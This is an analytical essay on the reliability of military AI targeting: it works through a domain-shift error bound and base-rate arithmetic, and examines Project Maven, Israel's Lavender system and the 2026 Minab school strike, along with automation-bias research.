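Distribution shift can take a model from desert, say, to snow, and learning theorists call the two settings domains. In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published what has become the standard bound on how badly the model can do after such a move. Error in use is at most the error in the training domain, plus a measure of the distance between the two domains, plus a term for how well any one model could do on both:

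**ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + D + λ**

- ε_use(h) and ε_train(h) are the shares of images that model h gets wrong in the snow and in the desert.
- D is the distance. Take any two models of the same type as h, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the desert and in the snow. D is the largest gap that any such pair shows.
- λ (lambda) is the lowest total that a single model of this type could reach by adding its desert error to its snow error.

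The proof uses the model with the lowest total error across desert and snow, called the best joint model. Whenever h is wrong in the snow, either the best joint model is wrong too or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the snow is at most D higher than in the desert, where they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to D gives the bound. The theorem covers a choice between two labels, such as "tank" and "not a tank", and a full detector can fail in more ways.

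If the desert error is 10%, D is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, the error in the snow cannot exceed 30%, though it could be much lower. If the three terms add up to more than 1, the bound is uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

The bound also gives a minimum value for D + λ when both error rates are known. Success fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, so error rose by 40 percentage points. If both figures are shares of images labelled correctly, D + λ was at least 0.4.

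To use the bound to certify that a system is safe, engineers would need all three terms. A test on new desert images estimates the first. They can in principle estimate D from unlabelled pictures of the new place, but D is often close to 1 for large neural networks, because such flexible models include pairs that agree on nearly every desert image and disagree on nearly every snowy one. Nobody can estimate λ without labelled pictures from the new place.

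λ matters most where the right label changes while the picture stays the same. If fighters use a certain pick-up truck in one war and farmers drive it in the next, a model that labels the truck correctly in the first war will be wrong in the second. No model that sees only the truck can be right in both.

So the theorem establishes that a model's success on its training data is by itself no evidence of success elsewhere, though it doesn't establish that the model must fail there.

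### Why war hides the distance

Companies that put image recognition into shops or cars can photograph the places where they will use it, but armed forces often can't. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds because of conditions that war tends to destroy. AI needs plentiful data and many opportunities for training, but war is confusing and rare. AI companies also work under the rule of law, which war lacks. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly in their more orderly, bureaucratic settings, where these conditions hold.

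When Project Maven started, the Pentagon had years of old drone footage that the team could not feed into current systems. Service members who volunteered to label images did it inconsistently, and some wrote swear words on them when they got frustrated. When the team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission.

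Equipment also changes during a war. In Ukraine, Maven's models struggled to recognise tanks. The label "tank" had been good enough in training, but the models could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

Concealment affects how well a model can be tested, because an army can photograph and label only the enemy vehicles it has found, and those are the ones in the open. A model may do well on these pictures and badly on vehicles under netting, which are missing from the test. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Opponents can also change what a sensor records so that a model mislabels it, and tests on ordinary images do not measure how often that will work.

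More varied training images help less if the tests stay narrow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a system whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it to improve its test results, they may fit it more closely to Europe and make it worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical landscapes.

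### High confidence in a wrong answer

A confidence score often doesn't drop in unfamiliar conditions, so it can't be relied on as a warning. The formula above always divides 100% among the classes on the list. If the list has launcher, lorry and bus, and the camera passes over a combine harvester, the formula still divides 100% among those three. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 again give 94% for "launcher". If some unusual feature of the harvester doubles the raw scores, the confidence rises to 99.7%.

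Many detectors also have a "none of these" option, but developers train that on examples too, and images collected over desert include few harvesters. Training raises the model's confidence in correct answers on the training images, but nothing in the procedure lowers its confidence on images unlike them.

Engineers call a confidence score calibrated if detections with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They can check and correct the scores using test images, but the correction holds only for similar images. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, described an experimental targeting system as "confidently wrong," according to Military Times. He said it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence stood at 90%.

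### What engineers can do about it

The most direct reply is to retrain the model on pictures from the new place. Manson's account of Ukraine is the best evidence that this works. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors gathered satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. The companies retrained their models on these images, and detection scores started to recover. By May 2022, about three months into the war, the corps was regularly passing targets to Ukraine.

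In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson speaks of retraining "overnight", but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both are plausible, because a training run can take much less time than getting the images. One Maven model might need 10,000 labelled pictures. If each takes a minute to label, 20 people can finish in a little over eight hours, but only once they have 10,000 pictures of the right equipment in the right season. Those pictures were easier to get in Ukraine, where the enemy had parked the equipment on a road and nobody was shooting at the satellites or the software companies. In a war with China, which the programme's founders had in mind, US satellites might come under attack early on. The Pentagon has tried to prepare by collecting images of Chinese ships in peacetime, but the results are still disappointing. Retraining lowers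 error in the new domain, often by a lot, but it comes after the first weeks of use.

A second piece of software can compare each new image with the training images and warn the user when they differ too much. This needs no labels, so it can work from the first day, and it would very likely have flagged the green background of the Philippines. The pick-up truck is harder to catch because it looks exactly like the trucks in the training data and only its owner has changed. Such a monitor detects something like D in the bound, but not λ. It can also make the system unusable. If it flags every image of a Ukrainian winter, analysts must either ignore the warnings or switch the detector off.

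Engineers can also have the model give no answer below a set confidence. This works if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Suppose a detector behaves like the Air Force system and makes 1,000 detections, 250 of them right, all with confidence close to 90%. A cut-off at 80% removes none of them, and a cut-off at 95% removes all of them, including the 250 right ones. If right answers still score higher, a modest set of labelled local images is enough to find a better cut-off. But the force needs those images first, and a stricter cut-off always means more missed targets.

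Combining sensors is the reply that best fits what the Maven Smart System already does. Radar and infrared can see through cloud that blocks an ordinary camera. If two sensors each raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless objects, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. If half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, the figure is about 5%. Shared causes are common in targeting, since a farmer's lorry has the shape of a lorry on radar and the heat of a lorry in infrared. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real targets. If each sensor independently finds 60% of them, the two together confirm only 36%.

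Extra cameras do solve some problems. Manson reports that a splash of seawater on a drone boat's only lens can make the software lose the ship it is tracking. A boat with several lenses should have this problem less often.

### What belongs to the method

Simpson said that the failure of the Air Force system was not "the algorithm's fault", because its developers had fed it the wrong training data. He was partly right, since better data would have raised the system's 25% accuracy. But its 90% confidence came from the method, which bases a model's confidence on the images its developers had and doesn't reliably signal when those images stop being relevant. An analyst who moves from desert to jungle will also do worse for a while, but will notice that the terrain has changed.

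Many of Maven's problems, such as flickering labels, careless volunteers, wiped hard drives and single lenses, were faults of data and engineering that money and patience can fix. The Pentagon is spending a lot, including $700 million on a labelling contract alone. The drop in performance in the Philippines was also a fault of this training set. But however much the Pentagon spends, it will still have to test the system on labelled local images before a commander can know the error rate in a new place. "Inherently unreliable" is too broad a description, because that error rate may turn out to be low.

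How much this ignorance matters depends on how the detector is used. Military planners told Manson that they would accept more error at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water, than in a city. A detector that only ranks 10,000 images for analysts to review can often be wrong without hurting anyone, provided that the analysts examine the images without assuming the detector is right and that the lower-ranked images are not needed to clear a suspect.

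*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* uses a behaviour-based definition to identify systems that need closer oversight. A system must meet two conditions. First, it cannot work without machine learning and carries the particular risks of machine learning, such as failure in unfamiliar environments. Second, it helps make decisions or give advice about lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it. The paper lists Project Maven among its examples. It calls the risks "structural features" of such systems but says that technical standards for validation can mitigate them.

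A rule that a model's approval expires when a force moves it to a new region would have kept Maven's detections out of target nominations for Ukraine during the first weeks of the war. Maven's scores were between 10% and 30%, so the corps would have lost little by waiting.

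## Lavender: classifying people as targets in Gaza

An analyst who checks one of Maven's yellow boxes can usually see whether it contains a tank. The Israeli system Lavender reportedly rated people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A photograph can't show membership, so analysts have to infer it from phone contacts, movements and other intelligence, which makes a wrong rating harder to notice and prove.

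The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used Lavender in the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023 by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) distinguishes Lavender from two other tools. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures as possible targets. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when one of those people enters a particular place, often the family home.

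### What the officers said

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. It draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. Sophia Goodfriend's own sources later confirmed, in *Kill Lists* (London Review of Books), that the army used all three tools widely, but this does not corroborate the investigation's figures.

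According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. People who resembled those members got high ratings. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Human Rights Watch cautions that nobody outside the army can fully know which features Lavender uses.

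The four best-known claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Who made it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked | Four officers | One officer called this the peak and said the number kept changing |
| About 10% marked wrongly | An unstated number of officers | From an internal check of several hundred marked people |
| Reviews of about 20 seconds | One officer, about the officer's own work | The officer checked only that the target was male |
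| 15 to 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Two officers | One said 15, the other up to 20, and the limit later changed |

The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. Some said the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the internal check. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. A ten per cent error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, but this is not a count of deaths, because the officers did not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

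### The army's answer

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) gives the army's denial in full. The army said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. In June, the IDF (2024) published a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, that presents both Lavender and the Gospel as support for intelligence analysts.

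The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture from February 2023. Human Rights Watch reports that in it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. Even if Lavender is a database, it could store a model's rating beside each name.

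Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. As summarised in Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang's *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), it suggests that the army may have meant Lavender to store intelligence on persons of interest but then used it to validate targets. This is plausible, since a unit under pressure can skip an independent examination that the rules require. One officer told +972 that superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets.

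Later work has added more arguments than measurements. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, describes Lavender as a tool for building profiles that the army then analyses. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their June 2026 paper, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. *Naza*, a documentary that won a prize at the 2026 Venice film festival, adds soldiers' accounts of the army's methods. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the 10% figure is still the officers' account of an internal check that no outsider has audited.

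### A rare group in a large population

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when it searches a large population for a small group. Suppose 30,000 of a territory's 1,000,000 adults are fighters. A system flags as fighters 90% of the actual fighters (27,000 people) and 1% of the 970,000 civilians (9,700 people). Of the 36,700 people flagged, 26% are civilians.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The general formula is:

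**wrong share = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]**

Here p is the share of adults who are fighters (the base rate), s is the share of fighters the system finds, and f is the share of civilians it wrongly flags (the false-flag rate). The system in the example wrongly flags 1% of civilians, but there are 32 civilians for every fighter, so it makes many errors. To cut the share of flagged people who are civilians to about 10% while still finding 27,000 fighters, it could wrongly flag only 3,000 civilians, a false-flag rate of about 0.3%.

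The officers' figures would imply an even lower rate. Lavender covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and 3,700 wrongly marked people would be about one resident in 600. If the 10% error figure is right, a defender could fairly call that selective.

The officers said that the only human check on junior targets before a bombing was to confirm that the person was male. In the example, if all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women, this check removes 4,850 women and lowers the share of civilians on the list from 26% to 15%, but it leaves the civilian men on the list.

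The share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged also depends on how high a rating someone needs before the system flags them. The next table varies this threshold for the same invented population. Its last column covers only the people added by each lower threshold.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Wrong share | Wrong share among those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 970 | 5% | |
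| Medium | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 49% |
| Low | 29,100 | 48,500 | 63% | 95% |

Once the threshold is low, most of the fighters are already on the list, and nearly everyone added by lowering it further is a civilian. One officer told +972 that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. The officer also said that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the machine started to flag police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate of 10% at one threshold cannot be used to estimate the error rate at a lower one, still less the error rate among the people added by lowering it.

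### Why nobody knows the error rate

What the army's analysts counted as a correct classification matters more than the size of their sample. If analysts check 300 people at random and find 10% misclassified, the margin of error is only about 3.4 percentage points either way.

According to +972, the analysts checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas ran a government as well as an armed wing. Suppose 270 of the 300 pass the check, but 27 of those are former members or civilian employees. The army would report an error rate of 10%, even though 19% of the sample were not fighters.

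The training data may have had the same fault. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained this way will tend to give high ratings to other people whose phone calls resemble those of civil defence workers.

Human Rights Watch says that the tool in the 2023 lecture used positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the model one group of known members and a second, much larger group about whom nobody has decided anything. The second group is mostly civilians, with some undiscovered members among them. In 2008 the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to get a probability of membership from such data:

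**chance that a person is a member = chance that a person with this data is already on the known list ÷ c**

The number c is the share of all members whom intelligence already knows about. If people with a certain pattern of calls have a 10% chance of being on the list of known members, each has a 50% chance of being a member when intelligence knows 20% of all members, and a 20% chance when it knows half. The developers must therefore estimate how many members intelligence has missed before they can say what a rating means.

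The formula also assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members, which was probably untrue in Gaza. One officer said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, but most of the people Lavender marked were junior. A model trained mainly on commanders could miss many ordinary fighters and flag civilians who, like commanders, talk to a lot of people.

Directly measuring how often the model wrongly flags civilians would require a large group of confirmed civilians, which data of this kind does not contain. To measure a rate of 0.3% to within 0.1 percentage points, the army would need about 11,500 people whose civilian status it had established without the intelligence used to train the model.

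The army could also investigate the people it has killed, but it seems to do this rarely. TRT Haber, the Turkish state news channel, cites a later +972 investigation as finding that the army recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after they were flagged, and that by August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of attacks. TRT is openly hostile to Israel, and these claims need confirmation from the army's records. If they are true and the army reuses those records as training data, the data will label wrongly flagged men as militants.

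### Whether a model can learn legal status

Better data would fix some of this. The officer who described the 20-second reviews said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a Hamas member had given to a son, a brother or a stranger. More recent information about who was using a phone would prevent many of these mistakes. Developers could also remove civil defence workers from the training data.

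Fresh data would also help with the effects of war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that displaced people in a devastated territory may change phones or move repeatedly. Suppose that before the war 30% of fighters and 5% of civilians moved house often. Frequent moves would then be a useful clue, because they would be six times as common among fighters. If 80% of each group moves often during the war, the clue is worthless, and a model that still relies on it will flag displaced families. Retraining could remove this error once the army had new labels it could trust.

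Legal status is harder to determine. The army told The Guardian that people are lawful targets if they are identified as members of an organised armed group or take a direct part in the fighting. Civilians who take part lose their protection only while they do so, and fighters who surrender get protection back. The ICRC's 2009 guidance counts people as members of an armed group only if their continuing role is to fight, but some states use a wider definition, so two lawyers who knew everything about a man could disagree about whether the army may attack him.

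One of +972's sources asked whether an unpaid helper counts as an operative, and whether someone who has left Hamas does. A man who left last year may have kept the same friends, phone and address, and so look the same in the data as a neighbour who stayed. As with the fighters' and farmers' pick-up trucks, more data of the same kind will not solve this.

Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithm develops its own criteria for suspicion, which do not come from the law of armed conflict. It adds that rating a whole population creates a presumption that people may be targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. Data can still be very good evidence of a person's legal status, as a recording of a man ordering a rocket launch would be. Some critics' conclusion that nobody can read legal status from patterns in data is therefore too strong if taken literally.

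The objection is much stronger against evidence of association. An analyst can listen to a recording of an order and judge what the man did, but hundreds of facts about whom he knows, such as a shared chat group, may still leave open what he does. Software that searches intercepts for orders to fire gives the analyst something to check, while a rating of 87 for resembling known members can be checked only by going back to the underlying intelligence. The law also sets no rating that would be enough to overcome the presumption of civilian status, so whoever sets the threshold is making a legal decision as well as a technical one. Partly for this reason, some proposals for a ban single out systems that target people.

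### Whether analysts would do better

Defenders of these tools reply that human analysts face the same base rates. Analysts who searched the same million adults as accurately as the system in the example would also wrongly flag 9,700 civilians, and they might well be less accurate. One officer, who told +972 that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Amy Neustein, in an opinion piece summarised by Lebanon24, adds that relying only on human checks in so little time might have pushed the army towards less precise methods.

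But analysts have not usually searched whole populations. According to +972, the army used to build a case against each of a few dozen senior operatives, cross-checking the evidence before it approved an attack. Suppose analysts start with specific leads on 5,000 people, half of whom are fighters. With the same accuracy as before, they flag 2,250 fighters and 25 civilians, so only about 1% of the people they flag are civilians. A model would do just as well on those 5,000 people, because the improvement comes from starting with leads.

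A second check can have a similar effect. If analysts examine all 36,700 flagged people using separate evidence, and again recognise 90% of the fighters and wrongly confirm 1% of the civilians, they approve 24,300 fighters and 97 civilians. Civilians fall from 26% of the people flagged to 0.4% of those approved. This works only if the evidence is separate, because an analyst who looks up the same phone records will tend to repeat the model's mistakes. At two hours a person, the check would also take 100 analysts working ten-hour days more than ten weeks, whereas one analyst spending 20 seconds on each person would finish in about 204 hours.

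The army and the officers disagree about this step. The base-rate argument applies almost in full if analysts did what the officers describe, but is much weaker if they carried out the independent examination that the army describes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, finds that the evidence suggests a concern with speed more than accuracy, but notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

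The army could use old cases to test whether Lavender identifies fighters more accurately than its analysts do. It would pick people at random from those whom Lavender had flagged and those whom it had not, and ask analysts to judge them without seeing Lavender's ratings. A separate panel would then decide who had been a fighter, using evidence that neither the model nor the analysts had used, such as captured personnel records. The army would have both methods nominate the same number of people and compare how many civilians each had picked. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the army said that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. This test could support the claim about accuracy.

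It would not show whether Lavender reduced civilian deaths, which also depended on when and how the army attacked. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and had the wrong man in ten of them, it would kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect classifier would prevent the ten mistaken attacks and spare the 110 civilians in those houses. The other 900 would still die, because commanders chose to attack fighters at home and accepted ten civilian deaths each time. The army says it does not carry out attacks when the expected civilian harm is excessive, and rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

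David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024). He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The Lavender case supports him in that the rules were the immediate cause of most of the deaths. But an army can't attack tens of thousands of junior fighters at home unless it has their names, and one officer said Israel did not have them before the war. Lavender may therefore have made the policy feasible, even where its ratings were right.

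So a second comparison would have to estimate how many attacks, and what kinds, the army would have made without Lavender. It could start with strike records from before and after the army approved wholesale use of the lists, but the ground invasion began soon after the approval and would make the difference hard to interpret.

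## The Minab school strike and what human review catches

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The planners believed the building belonged to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Several people reviewed the target before the launch. While Lavender's analysts had to infer what a man did from data about his phone, the school's playground was visible in recent satellite images.

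The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not published its report by September. The public knows about it mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike, according to a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. The official findings may differ from the account below.

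### How a school stayed in the target database

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the IRGC compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that by 2016 a fence separated the building from the base and it had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Military Times notes that the school also had a website and used social media. The naval base was still less than 100 yards away.

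The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the US database of possible targets. A former senior defence official, cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that it may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", but he gives no source. If he is right, staff checked the record and passed it rather than simply forgetting it.

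At least one analyst noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, which may describe the same event. Either way, the US government planned the strike using a different system from the one that held the right information.

Old records go wrong even if nobody makes a mistake when entering them. If a share r of the buildings in a database changes from military to civilian use each year, the share of records that are wrong after t years without a check is:

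**share out of date = 1 − (1 − r)^t**

If one building in 200 changes use each year (an invented rate), 4.9% of the records are wrong after ten years. A force that attacked 1,000 such targets without checking them would hit 49 civilian buildings. If analysts checked every record once a year, no more than about five would be out of date. In the earlier formula, N × e × m, failing to check the records raises e, the share of nominations that are wrong, before any software processes the list.

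### The days before the strike

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, planners had only days to assess and approve them because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before. IRGC naval forces were high on US Central Command's target list. Staff entered the school site, still labelled as an IRGC facility, into the Maven Smart System, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

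Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but much of that work now took minutes. Maven's image-recognition errors seem to have played no part, since the school's military label came from the old record and nobody has reported that a detector labelled the school as military.

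Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. Three of them said the Pentagon's target-development software did contain warnings. According to Common Dreams' summary of their account, senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the officers bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists.

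The two accounts are hard to combine. If the warnings appeared in Maven, the staff were right to expect them there, and their superiors overrode the warnings. If they appeared in some other program, people who looked only at Maven may have taken the lack of a warning as a good sign. Nobody has publicly said where the warnings appeared.

Civilian-harm mitigation teams provide a further check by mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was optional but had become routine, and the officials blamed its absence on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised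 doubts about the school.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all took part in reviewing the target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. People apparently had that authority at Minab and approved the strike on the school.

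### The attack, the dead and the UN finding

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. Officials cited by Bloomberg counted two missiles on the school building and its grounds. The missiles were Tomahawks. President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired them, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that neither Iran nor Israel has any.

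Estimates of the death toll differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the count that Minab's general prosecutor announced in early April. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gives the figures from Iranian state media.

| Origin of the count | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
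|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Minab's general prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 | Military Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

The prosecutor's count is the only one in the table with a full breakdown. Besides the pupils, it lists 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so some reports have probably confused the two.

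The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, as Hindustan Times notes. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but this did not address the evidence about verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

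These findings count against the strongest form of the Sisyphean objection. The law requires only what is feasible, so if the mission is right, US forces had a workable check and didn't carry it out.

### Whether the software was to blame

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting errors in it, and that no evidence pointed to its software, according to the Los Angeles Times. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly aimed at coordinates someone had supplied.

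Palantir has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve machine learning, gives the conclusion some support. A US aircraft bombed the embassy and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military databases still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target but did not manage to stop the strike.

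"Humans, not AI" explains where the wrong label came from, but not why reviewers repeatedly missed the error. The software could have contributed to that failure. In the formula, people were responsible for e, but Maven may have raised N, the number of nominations, and m, the share of wrong nominations that pass review.

N may not have mattered much for this building. The naval base next door was such a high priority that a much shorter list, drawn up by hand, might well have included the school too. The stronger case against the software concerns m. With a shorter list, reviewers would have had more time for each target, and without Maven, they could not have expected software to catch outdated intelligence.

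### What experiments show about people who check software

People usually think of automation bias as accepting a wrong recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission. Staff make an error of omission when they expect software to warn them and stop looking because it hasn't. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when an instrument needed attention. These students missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events.

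The correct reading was on the instruments in front of the students, much as the playground was in the satellite images, and the aid did not give them a false one. If the officials Bloomberg cited are right about what the staff expected of Maven, this old experiment is closer to Minab than most newer ones, which measure how often people follow bad advice.

The best-known military example of the newer kind is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty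 of the task and describing the adviser as highly competent also made a difference.

The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. Still, the result is worrying for a force that adopts a platform quickly. The Pentagon made Maven a cornerstone of its operations within about a year, and many of the new users may have known just enough about AI to trust it too much.

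A 2025 trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt that more training is the answer. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in the use of AI, cases to diagnose with help from a language model. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice that half of the doctors received. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

The effect of time pressure is less certain than critics of military AI tend to assume. In another 2025 study, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the specialists rely more on the advice when it was wrong. With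 so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

None of these experiments reproduces a targeting process, in which several people review the same target and can ask for new images. They give good reason to expect m to be well above zero when people work with software, but they can't establish its value for Central Command.

### How volume weakens review

Reviewers with less time for each target will miss more errors, as in the earlier assisted case, even if they have no automation bias. A simple model shows how fast m can rise. Suppose that a reviewer who looks at a wrong target has a 50% chance of spotting the error in the first half hour, and a 50% chance of spotting it in each further half hour if it is still there. Then:

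**m = (1/2)^(t ÷ 30)**, where t is the number of minutes spent on each target

In the next table, the force has 500 hours in total for review, and 1% of nominations are wrong. All the figures are invented.

| Nominations (N) | Minutes for each | Wrong nominations missed (m) | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 120 | 6% | 0.2 |
| 500 | 60 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 50% | 5 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 71% | 14 |

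Between the first row and the third, nominations rise fourfold and wrongful strikes about 32-fold, because the list contains four times as many errors and reviewers are eight times as likely to miss each one. To hold m at 6% with 1,000 nominations, the force would need 2,000 hours of review, four times as many as it has. Software that saves time preparing the list makes the process safer only if the force spends enough of that time checking it.

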